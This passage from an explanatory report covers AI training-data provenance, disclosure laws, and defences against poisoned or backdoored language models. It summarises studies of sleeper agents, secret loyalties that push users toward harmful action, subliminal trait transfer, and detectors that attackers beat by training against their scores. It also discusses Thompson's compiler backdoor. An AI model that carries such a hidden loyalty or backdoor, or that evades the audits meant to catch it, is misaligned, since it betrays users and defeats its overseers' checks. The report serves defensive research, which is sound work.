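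An auditor can check that the builder applied the listed transformations by rerunning the recorded code on the recorded input and comparing the output's hash with the recorded one. Rerunning 300 of the 10,000 shards would very probably catch a builder who falsified 1 percent of them, but would have only a 3 percent chance of catching one who falsified a single shard. Some steps can't be repeated exactly, such as having a language model rewrite a page, because its wording may vary from run to run. For those, the auditor has to trust the system that ran the step and signed the result. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its hash trees and training ledger show that the records are intact, not that the training was computed correctly.

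It is much harder to show that the list is complete. If an insider adds 250 poisoned documents by a route that nobody logs, every file on the list will still pass every check. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that many training programs let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a run that is already under way. They describe three ways to capture what goes in:

- The programs that load data can log each dataset, but someone has to add logging to every program that could load one.
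- The storage system's own logs record every file that any program opens, but it is often hard to match those entries to particular datasets and models.
- A sandbox can restrict a job to the files on its manifest and record everything the job reads and writes.

Only the sandbox gives good evidence that the manifest is complete, and only if nobody can run any part of the training outside it. An auditor therefore has to inspect the sandbox and its access controls, because reading the manifest won't show what was left out. The manifest also has to include the starting checkpoint, since the checkpoint's weights could already contain a backdoor. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that training is hard to sandbox, partly because it uses specialised hardware.

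Lineage cannot establish that the content is harmless. That would take evidence of how the text affects a model trained on it, which even inspecting the text can't reliably provide. Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. C2PA's guidance goes too far when it says that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions", because if the builder signed a page that was already poisoned, the signature would only show that the page hadn't changed since.

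Once someone finds a poisoned document, the builder can use the record to trace every shard, synthetic text and checkpoint that descends from it. A proposal for the SciPy (2025) conference would put signed records of models and datasets in one system, so that an organisation could find out which of its models had trained on a poisoned dataset. Without such records, the organisation might have to treat all its models as suspect.

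### Signatures, ingredient lists and official guidance

Several standards already cover parts of such a record. The simplest is a bill of materials, which lists what went into a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on the minimum contents of one for AI. For each dataset, these include a hash, the origin, the collection method, the processing steps, a description of how any synthetic data was made, and whether the dataset contains personal or national security data. The list is voluntary, and it has no field for the mixture or the order in which the model was trained on the data. The working group writes that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain unless organisations connect it to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

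Software companies also use build provenance, a signed record of how a product was made. The best-known scheme is SLSA, a set of increasingly strict security levels that Google published in 2021. It grew out of an internal system that requires several people to approve each code change and uses build servers hardened against tampering. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting SLSA for its models but that its data provenance did not yet show whether anyone had altered the data. They had not decided whether to record only the address of each dataset or hash every record in it. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that SLSA and the signing service Sigstore still largely do not cover data lineage.

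Model signing is further along. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a signing tool built with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool hashes each of a model's files and signs a manifest that lists them. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that supports the work, calls model signing a first step and plans to extend it to datasets. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes a specification that covers training corpora as well as weights, but it is not an adopted standard.

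A signing tool helps only if people use it. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face let developers sign their uploads with personal keys, but few did, probably because managing the keys is tedious and error-prone.

C2PA's content credentials are signed metadata that record who made a file and how. They began as labels for photos and videos, but C2PA's guidance also applies them to training data. A model's credential can list its datasets as "ingredients", each with a hash, and a fine-tuned model's credential can list both the base model and the tuning data. Text files can't contain the credential, so it is stored in a separate file.

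The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners draws on many of these methods. It recommends hashes for all data, signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and a ledger that allows additions but no changes to past entries. It also says that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, which would give an investigator a name to start from. The guidance recommends content credentials too, with the caveat that they don't show whether the content is true.

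The same guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". A careful supplier can honestly sign that only because of the word "known", so the certificate doesn't rule out a well-made attack, which the supplier wouldn't know about. The guidance also says model developers should give assurances about the data and sources they used, and it urges caution with any model that comes without these assurances. By that standard, intelligence agencies should be cautious when they buy models from developers who disclose little about their data.

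Tan and colleagues propose a program to enforce such rules. It would check the records of all datasets, models and software packages before they enter a trusted system, then admit, block or quarantine each one. The paper includes a plan for testing the program but reports no results.

### What disclosure laws have produced

The EU and California both require developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, each general-purpose model needs a public summary based on the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The requirement took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to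 €15 million or 3 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content in January 2026, none from a major developer. By early August there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It thought another 20 models needed a summary, though that number depends on the lab's view of which models need their own. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT 5.6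 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, which may be legal if Sol is built on Luna.

Most developers said they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so no one can trace the data to specific pages in the archive. Under the template, developers were supposed to list the domains their own crawlers visited, but none of the summaries included them. Some summaries were too vague to show what the developer had done. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

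Documentation was patchy before these laws too. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hugging Face in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard document that describes a model. Existing documents can also be wrong. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems in widely used corpora. Errors are harder to find than gaps because an outsider can see that a summary leaves out a crawler's name, but can't compare the rest with a corpus the developer keeps private.

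California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires high-level summaries in 12 categories for generative AI systems made available since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, explain that it also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. xAI sued to overturn the law. In March a judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

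The EU wrote its rule largely to help people enforce copyright and data protection rights, not to expose tampering. An auditor can't match a general description of a corpus to particular files, so the description can't establish any of the five claims. A buyer can still use it to decide what to ask about, such as whether the developer trained on users' conversations or on synthetic data.

### Following text that a model wrote

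Suppose a model writes ten exercises based on the pump page. The record for each exercise should contain the instruction the model received and hashes of the page, the model and the result. If the page later proves to be poisoned, the builder can find all ten exercises, even if none of them mentions the manufacturer. Finding them matters because planted claims often survive rewriting.

The model that wrote the exercises also has a lineage. If it is another developer's open model, a hash identifies its weights exactly, but the builder usually can't trace the lineage further because the developer has not released the training corpus. The builder then has a complete record of the new text but almost no record of the training data that influenced it.

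Even a short lineage record is useful. Banerjee and Aarne call it critical to record which model generated each synthetic sample, to guard against subliminal learning between related models. The model's name may not be enough, since two models with different names can share a base model. The G7 list therefore covers a model's ancestry, including any models used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

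Distillation is hard to trace when nobody discloses it. A contractor paid to write answers might paste them from a chatbot, and the vendor might unknowingly sell them as human work. Much of the AI-written text on the web is also unlabeled. In each case, the builder could truthfully record where it obtained the text without knowing which model wrote it. C2PA lets developers attach a signed statement that forbids others to train on a model's output. Honest builders can learn the developer's wishes from the statement, but anyone can copy the text without it.

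Phantom Transfer makes this a security problem as well as a commercial one, because a vendor could unknowingly pass on a hidden preference from an undisclosed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests that a model might help reconstruct missing provenance, but warns that it could invent an answer. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer vendors to supply records of who handled the data at each stage, and say researchers still need to work out how to make such assurances credible. Until then, a builder who wants to know who wrote a set of answers will probably have to supervise the writing.

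### Is it worth tracking everything?

The most direct argument for full tracking comes from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). This research note, published in January, considers how an AI company could stop someone from planting a secret loyalty. It compares three levels of security:

| | Tracks all training data | Tests the finished model | Prevents swaps after testing |
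|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. A perfect lineage record would do little to protect them there, because an attacker could openly train a copy of the model to be disloyal, without poisoning the corpus, and install it in place of the one that passed the tests.

Under Plan B, the attacker has to change the real model but can add data that nobody records. The testers then have to find an unknown behaviour, perhaps triggered by an unknown password, without any data to search for clues. Under Plan A, the attacker can't add unrecorded data, so the company can filter everything before training and use the saved data afterwards to decide what to test for.

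Tracking could also help where inspection fails. Forethought worries that someone with access to a half-trained model could create innocent-looking data that pushes that particular model towards a secret loyalty. A filter might not flag the text, but a lineage record would show that someone had generated it partway through training. The company could then refuse all such data unless it had vetted the source.

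Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end and thinks defenders would have a strong advantage under Plan A. It labels the note as rough and reports no experiments, so both views are judgements. The case against relying on Plan B still seems strong, since an insider could easily add enough documents to an unrecorded corpus to create a simple backdoor. The claim about Plan A is less certain because it depends on filters and tests that can recognise poison in the data available to defenders, and Phantom Transfer is a reason to doubt that they always can.

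One objection to full tracking is the amount of storage it needs. Banerjee and Aarne warn of "major storage bottlenecks" if a company saves the weights and other details at every training step. A snapshot of a model with 500 billion weights takes 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight, so saving one at each of the 2.5 million steps of a run on the reference corpus would take 2.5 million terabytes.

Recording only the data takes far less storage. The hashes of all 10 billion documents take 320 gigabytes, and a list of their order in training takes about 80 more. The text itself takes roughly 40 terabytes. Raw web pages need more space, since a single Common Crawl archive holds 400 terabytes, but even dozens of archives would take less than 1 percent of the space needed for the snapshots. Storage is therefore a poor reason not to track the data, even though it is a good reason not to save every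 version of the weights.

Another drawback of a complete archive is that it preserves the passwords, personal records and leaked documents that the filters removed. In its guidance, the NSA prefers a database that only allows additions, but accepts that builders may need to delete old material. A builder who deletes a page's text can keep its hash, which can show that the page was in the corpus if another copy turns up. Without such a copy, nobody can run a better filter on the text.

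The demand on researchers' time is harder to estimate. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that adding provenance afterwards is difficult. Banerjee and Aarne say that "productivity taxes" discourage companies from adopting many of these measures. Google reduced the burden for ordinary software by having its build service sign everything automatically, so engineers didn't have to change how they worked. It also introduced the rules in small stages.

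A company could exempt experiments if nothing from them reaches the final model, but researchers often don't know in advance which experiment will produce the filter or synthetic data that everyone later uses. Automatic logging from the start avoids having to guess. Forethought likewise suggests that companies may need to build the infrastructure well before the danger arrives. It accepts Plan B as a temporary measure while they build it, and would devote about 55 percent of additional research effort to Plan B, because companies that develop superhuman AI within a few years may not have finished building anything better.

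## Can tests on the finished model replace checks on its data?

If a test could show that a suspect model was safe, no one would need a clean rebuild. A rebuild involves inspecting the reference corpus and then training on it for 2.5 million steps, while one of the scanners described below collects 510 outputs from the model and runs some follow-up checks.

If a test finds a working trigger, anyone can confirm it by typing it in and watching the model misbehave, but a negative result is harder to interpret. The model may be clean, or the tester may not have tried the right input. A rebuild is worthwhile only if that doubt remains large.

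### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. This secret loyalty is narrower than the kind Banerjee and Aarne fear most, which needs no trigger. But the trigger here is a kind of situation, so an auditor can't find it by trying one phrase after another.

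The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met the condition, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations that didn't meet it and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. Much of this precision came from training examples of the model refusing. A model trained without them also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians 19 percent of the time, mostly when those politicians resembled the principal. This spillover would help an auditor, but an attacker can remove most of it by including the refusal examples.

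The audits were based only on the models' answers. They used five techniques, such as direct questions and text for the model to continue, with 30 answers per technique at each level of auditor knowledge. The table gives the percentage of those 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. The last three columns are for models with 7 billion weights whose poisoned training data had been diluted with ordinary conversations.

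| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 12.5% poison | 6.25% poison | 3.125% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The principal | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

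An auditor who knew only the principal got the best result, 17 percent, by asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions. Dilution made the loyalty harder to detect but barely weakened it. The loyalty still appeared in 56 to 65 percent of the conversations that met the condition.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program in which another model conducts the audit. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untrained ones until it was given both the principal and the condition. Even then, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for its loyal counterpart. An auditor who guesses correctly therefore still has to compare the suspected principal with other politicians. When the team did this for the 7-billion-weight model, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

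These tests are small, so zero out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and an auditor who can ask thousands of questions might do better. The team also planted the loyalty by fine-tuning, and each diluted model still saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a few documents on the web could do the same. In the same set-up, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after about 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. If pretraining behaves similarly, 250 documents would be far too few for a loyalty of this kind.

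### Why reading the data worked better

The same study had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were. The instructions didn't mention loyalties or politicians. In the set with 12.5 percent poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of five were poisoned, and at 3.125 percent, one of three was.

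The monitor's task was easier than the auditors' because a poisoned conversation contains both the condition and the response. A reader of the data only has to notice an assistant encouraging violence. Someone who has only the model must first trigger that response by guessing the politician and convincingly playing the right kind of user.

But these figures give the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flagged. A random hundred conversations from each of the three sets would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to half of the poisoned ones or fewer. That is enough to start an investigation, as Lamerton and Roger point out, but only because poison was so common in these sets.

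A pretraining corpus is much harder to check. In the most diluted set, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 ordinary conversations. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 200 million documents in the reference corpus. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly include none of an attacker's, whether there were 250 or 60,000. The poison in this study was also openly harmful, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that disguised data, such as Phantom Transfer's, might get past the monitor. Their result is a good reason to read a fine-tuning set before using it, but weak evidence that this method can clear a web-scale corpus.

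### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its internal processing as well as its answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers the model has memorised. The scanner gets the model to output fragments of its fine-tuning data and picks out recurring strings. It then measures which of these strings disturb the model's internal processing and make its output less varied, and tries the ten best candidates. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

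The method in Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly too, so the method compares each token's score $s$ with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

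$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the token's average score in the clean models and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The token with the highest $z$ is the best guess at part of the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails, since these may be close to the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) takes the simplest approach, which is to try a long list of candidate triggers and rank them by how often each produces the behaviour the auditor fears. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test this method.

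| Study | What the auditor needs | What it found | False alarms | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A way to score the suspected behaviour | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | 14 billion weights |
| Khilar | A trusted original and about five clean fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models | About 0.5 billion |
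| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and a wide range of prompts | Prompts related to the hidden behaviour, ranked well above chance | No rate per model, because it ranks prompts | Mostly about 7 billion |
| Hughes and colleagues | The feared behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | Varies widely; in one model, 97% of random candidates also worked | 70 billion |

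The first two false alarm rates come from too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 percent, and with none in six it could be nearly 40 percent.

*ToxScreen* put the real trigger on its list of about 24,000 tokens, so ranking it first shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger, but not that the auditor could have found it. A list of every two-token phrase from the same vocabulary would have 576 million entries. Automated searches that were not given the trigger never found it. They returned jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

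Of the backdoors in this collection, the one that most resembles a loyalty made models hostile to one famous person whenever he was mentioned. An auditor testing a list of odd tokens would miss this backdoor unless they already suspected his name.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5). TrojAI, a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, likewise concluded that weight analysis works much worse on large, complex models.

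Attackers can also train against a known test. When Khilar added the detector's score to the backdoor's training as a penalty, the detector missed every backdoor. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. Haselhorst and colleagues report that a similar attack on their method failed unless it also weakened the hidden behaviour, but their attacker didn't know which prompts the defender would use. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that even when attackers don't try to evade detection, a detector's success depends heavily on how intensively they train the model on the poisoned data.

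For a rebuild, the most serious gap in these tests is poisoned pretraining data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Khilar, looked for backdoors added by fine-tuning. If the poison was already in the pretraining corpus, the "trusted original" would have the backdoor too, and subtracting its weights would remove much of the evidence. The Microsoft scanner depends on the model having memorised the poison, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in one backdoor they had planted. The Hubble experiments suggest that a few hundred documents among 10 billion would leave an even fainter trace.

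Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor. If the Microsoft scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors and never flags a clean model, a negative result reduces that chance to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.12}{0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.90} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The test would be very useful against simple, fixed backdoors like those in the experiment, which are the kind the 88 percent applies to. If the attacker used a kind the scanner can't detect, a negative result leaves the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent, and the agency doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces.

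### Can further training remove a backdoor?

An agency could try to train a backdoor away without finding it, but this failed in the best-known experiment. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents, and put them through standard safety training. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train against it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

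Newer evidence is more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still considers ordinary safety training unreliable, but cites a specialised form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. In the agent experiments described earlier, training on clean data weakened an ordinary backdoor much more than one designed to last.

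Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model. They deleted half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, the two main kinds of component in these models. This cut the average success rate of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests from 21 percent to 10 or 7 percent, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. Deleting 90 percent reduced the models' knowledge scores to the level of guessing, but the success rate of these backdoors rose from 46 percent to between 61 and 81 percent.

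Finding traces of a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor either. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the detector had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified prompts containing a known trigger almost perfectly from the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

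An agency that doesn't know the trigger also has no good way to check whether a treatment worked, because it will see normal behaviour both before and after. Researchers can check because they planted the trigger and can try it again. More clean training probably makes a simple backdoor less likely to survive, but nobody can say how much is enough for an unknown one.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

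*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because a secret loyalty must serve someone in particular. An auditor who can't list every way a model might go wrong can still list the governments, executives and other powerful actors who might want to corrupt it. With 50 such principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, a full search would take 100,000 conversations. A government could probably run that many, but Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad search computationally prohibitive. Listing the conditions may be the larger problem, since an auditor could easily leave out the right one.

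Defenders have other advantages. They can plant loyalties in their own models, as Lamerton and Roger did, and study the traces the attack leaves. An attacker who wants to know whether the attack worked needs a way to detect the loyalty, which a defender might discover. An attacker is also unlikely to corrupt every developer's model in the same way, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers and using their models to check one another. This works less well if the developers train on the same poisoned source, such as a web archive or synthetic data from one model.

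Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) takes the opposite position. Engineers can take apart an ordinary program they don't trust to work out what it does, but no one can yet do this with a model's weights. Semgrep sells security software, so it has an interest in the subject, but it also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It compares the problem to one Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a runnable program, and Thompson described a corrupted one that secretly added a backdoor to new versions of itself, so reading their source code would not reveal it.

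Khilar cites proofs of a stronger version of this claim for some kinds of network. They show that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can detect, and that for one class of networks no test can detect them at all. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only poison data is more limited, because ordinary training has to be able to learn the backdoor. Kaneko argues that this limit also makes it possible to reconstruct the backdoor from the weights. If Kaneko is right, hidden behaviour planted through a corpus is in principle easier to find than behaviour planted by a hostile supplier.

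The two positions mostly apply to different defenders. A developer can read the training data, log changes to it and investigate its own staff. An agency that has only the downloaded weights can do none of this, and Semgrep is currently right about its situation. Testing can give the agency grounds to reject a model, but a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

Tests are more useful to someone who also has the data, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining the two. If a filter flags a strange phrase in 300 documents, the builder can train on the cleaned corpus and then try that phrase on the finished model. An auditor with only the weights would have to find the same phrase among hundreds of millions of candidates. Forethought argues for tracking all training data partly because the data can guide tests in this way.

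## What has to be replaced when a model is rebuilt from inspected inputs?

An agency that can't clear a suspect model by testing it can train a replacement. The replacement may still inherit a flaw, because the old model may have written part of the training text, scored the web pages or written the program that runs the training. Software engineers have long had the same problem with compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs.

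### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes two harmless tricks and then an attack that uses them. One trick is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, plus any extra text its author chooses.

The other trick shows that a compiler can contain information that has disappeared from its source code. Thompson's example is the C compiler, which is itself written in C. To make it accept `\v` for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11, engineers first write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the newly compiled version already translates `\v` as 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the one before.

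Thompson combined the tricks to hide a password. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the compiled program. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another corrupted compiler.

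Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they did not write. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's paper describes a way to detect such an attack, which requires a second compiler, ideally by different authors. Call the suspect compiler $A$, its source code $s$ and the second compiler $T$, and let $c(s, X)$ be the file that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The check has three steps:

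1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and confirm that the result is identical to $A$. If it isn't, something uncontrolled, such as a time stamp, may be changing the output, and the final comparison could fail for innocent reasons.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result should behave as $A$ is supposed to, but its bytes will differ because $T$ translates code in its own way.
3. Compile $s$ again with the program from step 2. Two programs that behave the same way produce the same file from the same source, so if $A$ matches its source,

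$$c(s, c(s, T)) = A.$$

If the two files differ by even one bit, either $A$ contains something that its source doesn't, or one of the method's assumptions was wrong. $A$ can't interfere with the result because it doesn't run in steps 2 and 3.

The second compiler can contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect this comparison, so an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler prefers a second compiler that is older than the first, since its developers could hardly have planned for a program that did not exist yet. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, with the widely used GCC compiler as the check. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Wheeler's dissertation, adds a formal proof and demonstrations on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

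A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If engineers use version 2 to compile version 3, version 3 can be corrupt even though its source is clean.

### How far the comparison with models goes

A model can also pass a trait to its successors through subliminal learning, which leaves nothing readable in their training data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the number-list experiment to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained each later generation from a fresh copy of the original Qwen on numbers written by the previous generation. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its immediate successors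 in 55.6 percent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. When the team removed Qwen's standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Its internal activity still showed the trait, which a test of its answers alone would have missed.

The conditions in these chains favoured transmission. Every generation started from the same base model and used the kind of low-rank fine-tuning that seems to help such traits spread, and the team chose two of the three starting models because they produced plenty of usable numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no transfer in Ministral, another model family, even after one step. Unlike Thompson's code, which copied itself exactly, a model's trait may fade or fail to pass on at all.

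The pop-up attack has a counterpart in model-written data. A developer might use a poisoned model for three months to write exercises, then retire it. If those exercises stay in the corpus, they can affect the next model even though the developer's current model is clean. A builder therefore has to check every model that contributed to the inputs, including retired ones.

Wheeler's test itself doesn't work on models, because it relies on an exact match. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, two runs of the same training procedure normally produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either model was tampered with. Comparing behaviour is a much weaker test, because two sound models will answer many questions differently, and a backdoored model may match a sound one on every question a tester tries. Wheeler's method can still check the compilers that build the training software.

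Model builders have one advantage over compiler authors, because training can start from random numbers without an earlier model, while a compiler written in its own language needs an earlier compiler to translate it. An old model affects the new one only if the builder uses something the old model produced. The builder can replace each of those things, though each replacement has drawbacks.

### What to keep and what to replace

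Besides text and software, a rebuild needs material for turning the trained model into an assistant, such as preference data and a reward model. Preference data consists of pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. A reward model is a separate model that learns from these pairs to score answers, and its scores guide reinforcement learning.

| Input | How it could carry a flaw over | What to do |
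|---|---|---|
| Raw text | It may contain secrets or planted documents | Inspect |
| Synthetic text | It may contain false claims or hidden traits from the model that wrote it | Discard anything from the suspect model or its relatives; regenerate the rest with a trusted model |
| Filter classifiers | A corrupt filter can let chosen pages through or give them extra weight | Regenerate from inspected examples |
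| Tokeniser | Its vocabulary comes from another corpus and may include odd or secret strings | Inspect or regenerate |
| Starting weights | They may contain a backdoor from earlier training | Discard |
| Preference data | The people or models that labelled it may have favoured a hidden slant | Inspect human labels; regenerate those from a suspect model |
| Reward models | They may reward the behaviour the builder wants to remove | Discard and train new ones |
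| Training code | It can change data or weights during the run | Inspect, then regenerate the executable files from source |
| Code written by the suspect model | It may contain deliberate flaws | Discard and rewrite |

Ettinger and colleagues published unusually full details of Olmo 3, which show how many of its inputs came from other developers' models. Its tokeniser derives from one of OpenAI's. The team used Google's Gemma models to identify PDFs that contained private information. Midtraining, a stage after the main pretraining run, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. About 58 percent of that text was synthetic, including reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. An organisation that repeated the Olmo recipe exactly would keep all of these dependencies.

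The Olmo team used a filter classifier's quality scores to decide whether to keep a page and how often to repeat it in training. In an example they give, training drops the lowest-scoring 40 percent of the text and uses the top 5 percent seven times. An attacker who corrupted the classifier could get 250 planted documents used seven times each, or 1,750 times in total. Retraining the classifier takes little compute, but the builder also has to inspect its training examples, which for the Olmo team included WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

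A text tokeniser is among the easiest inputs to inspect because its vocabulary is a readable list. At ten seconds per entry, one person could read 100,000 entries in about 280 hours. Image tokenisers are harder to inspect. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes using another developer's neural network to turn pictures into tokens. Nobody can read that network as a list, so a builder should treat it with the same suspicion as starting weights.

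Synthetic text is hard to give up because developers use it to teach models skills they want. A builder can replace it by training one model on inspected text written by people, having that model write training exercises, and then training a second model on both the inspected text and the exercises. If the models are the same size, this roughly doubles the computing needed. This method keeps out hidden traits from other developers' models, but any planted claim that got past inspection can still reach the second model through the first model's writing.

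The builder has to trace where both the answers and the labels in preference data came from. The Apertus team collected answers from a pool of models and had another model judge them. For some subjects, a builder can use a program instead of a reward model to check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, as the Apertus and Olmo teams do in part of their reinforcement learning. The builder then has to inspect the checking program and the problems it marks.

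### Code that a suspect model wrote

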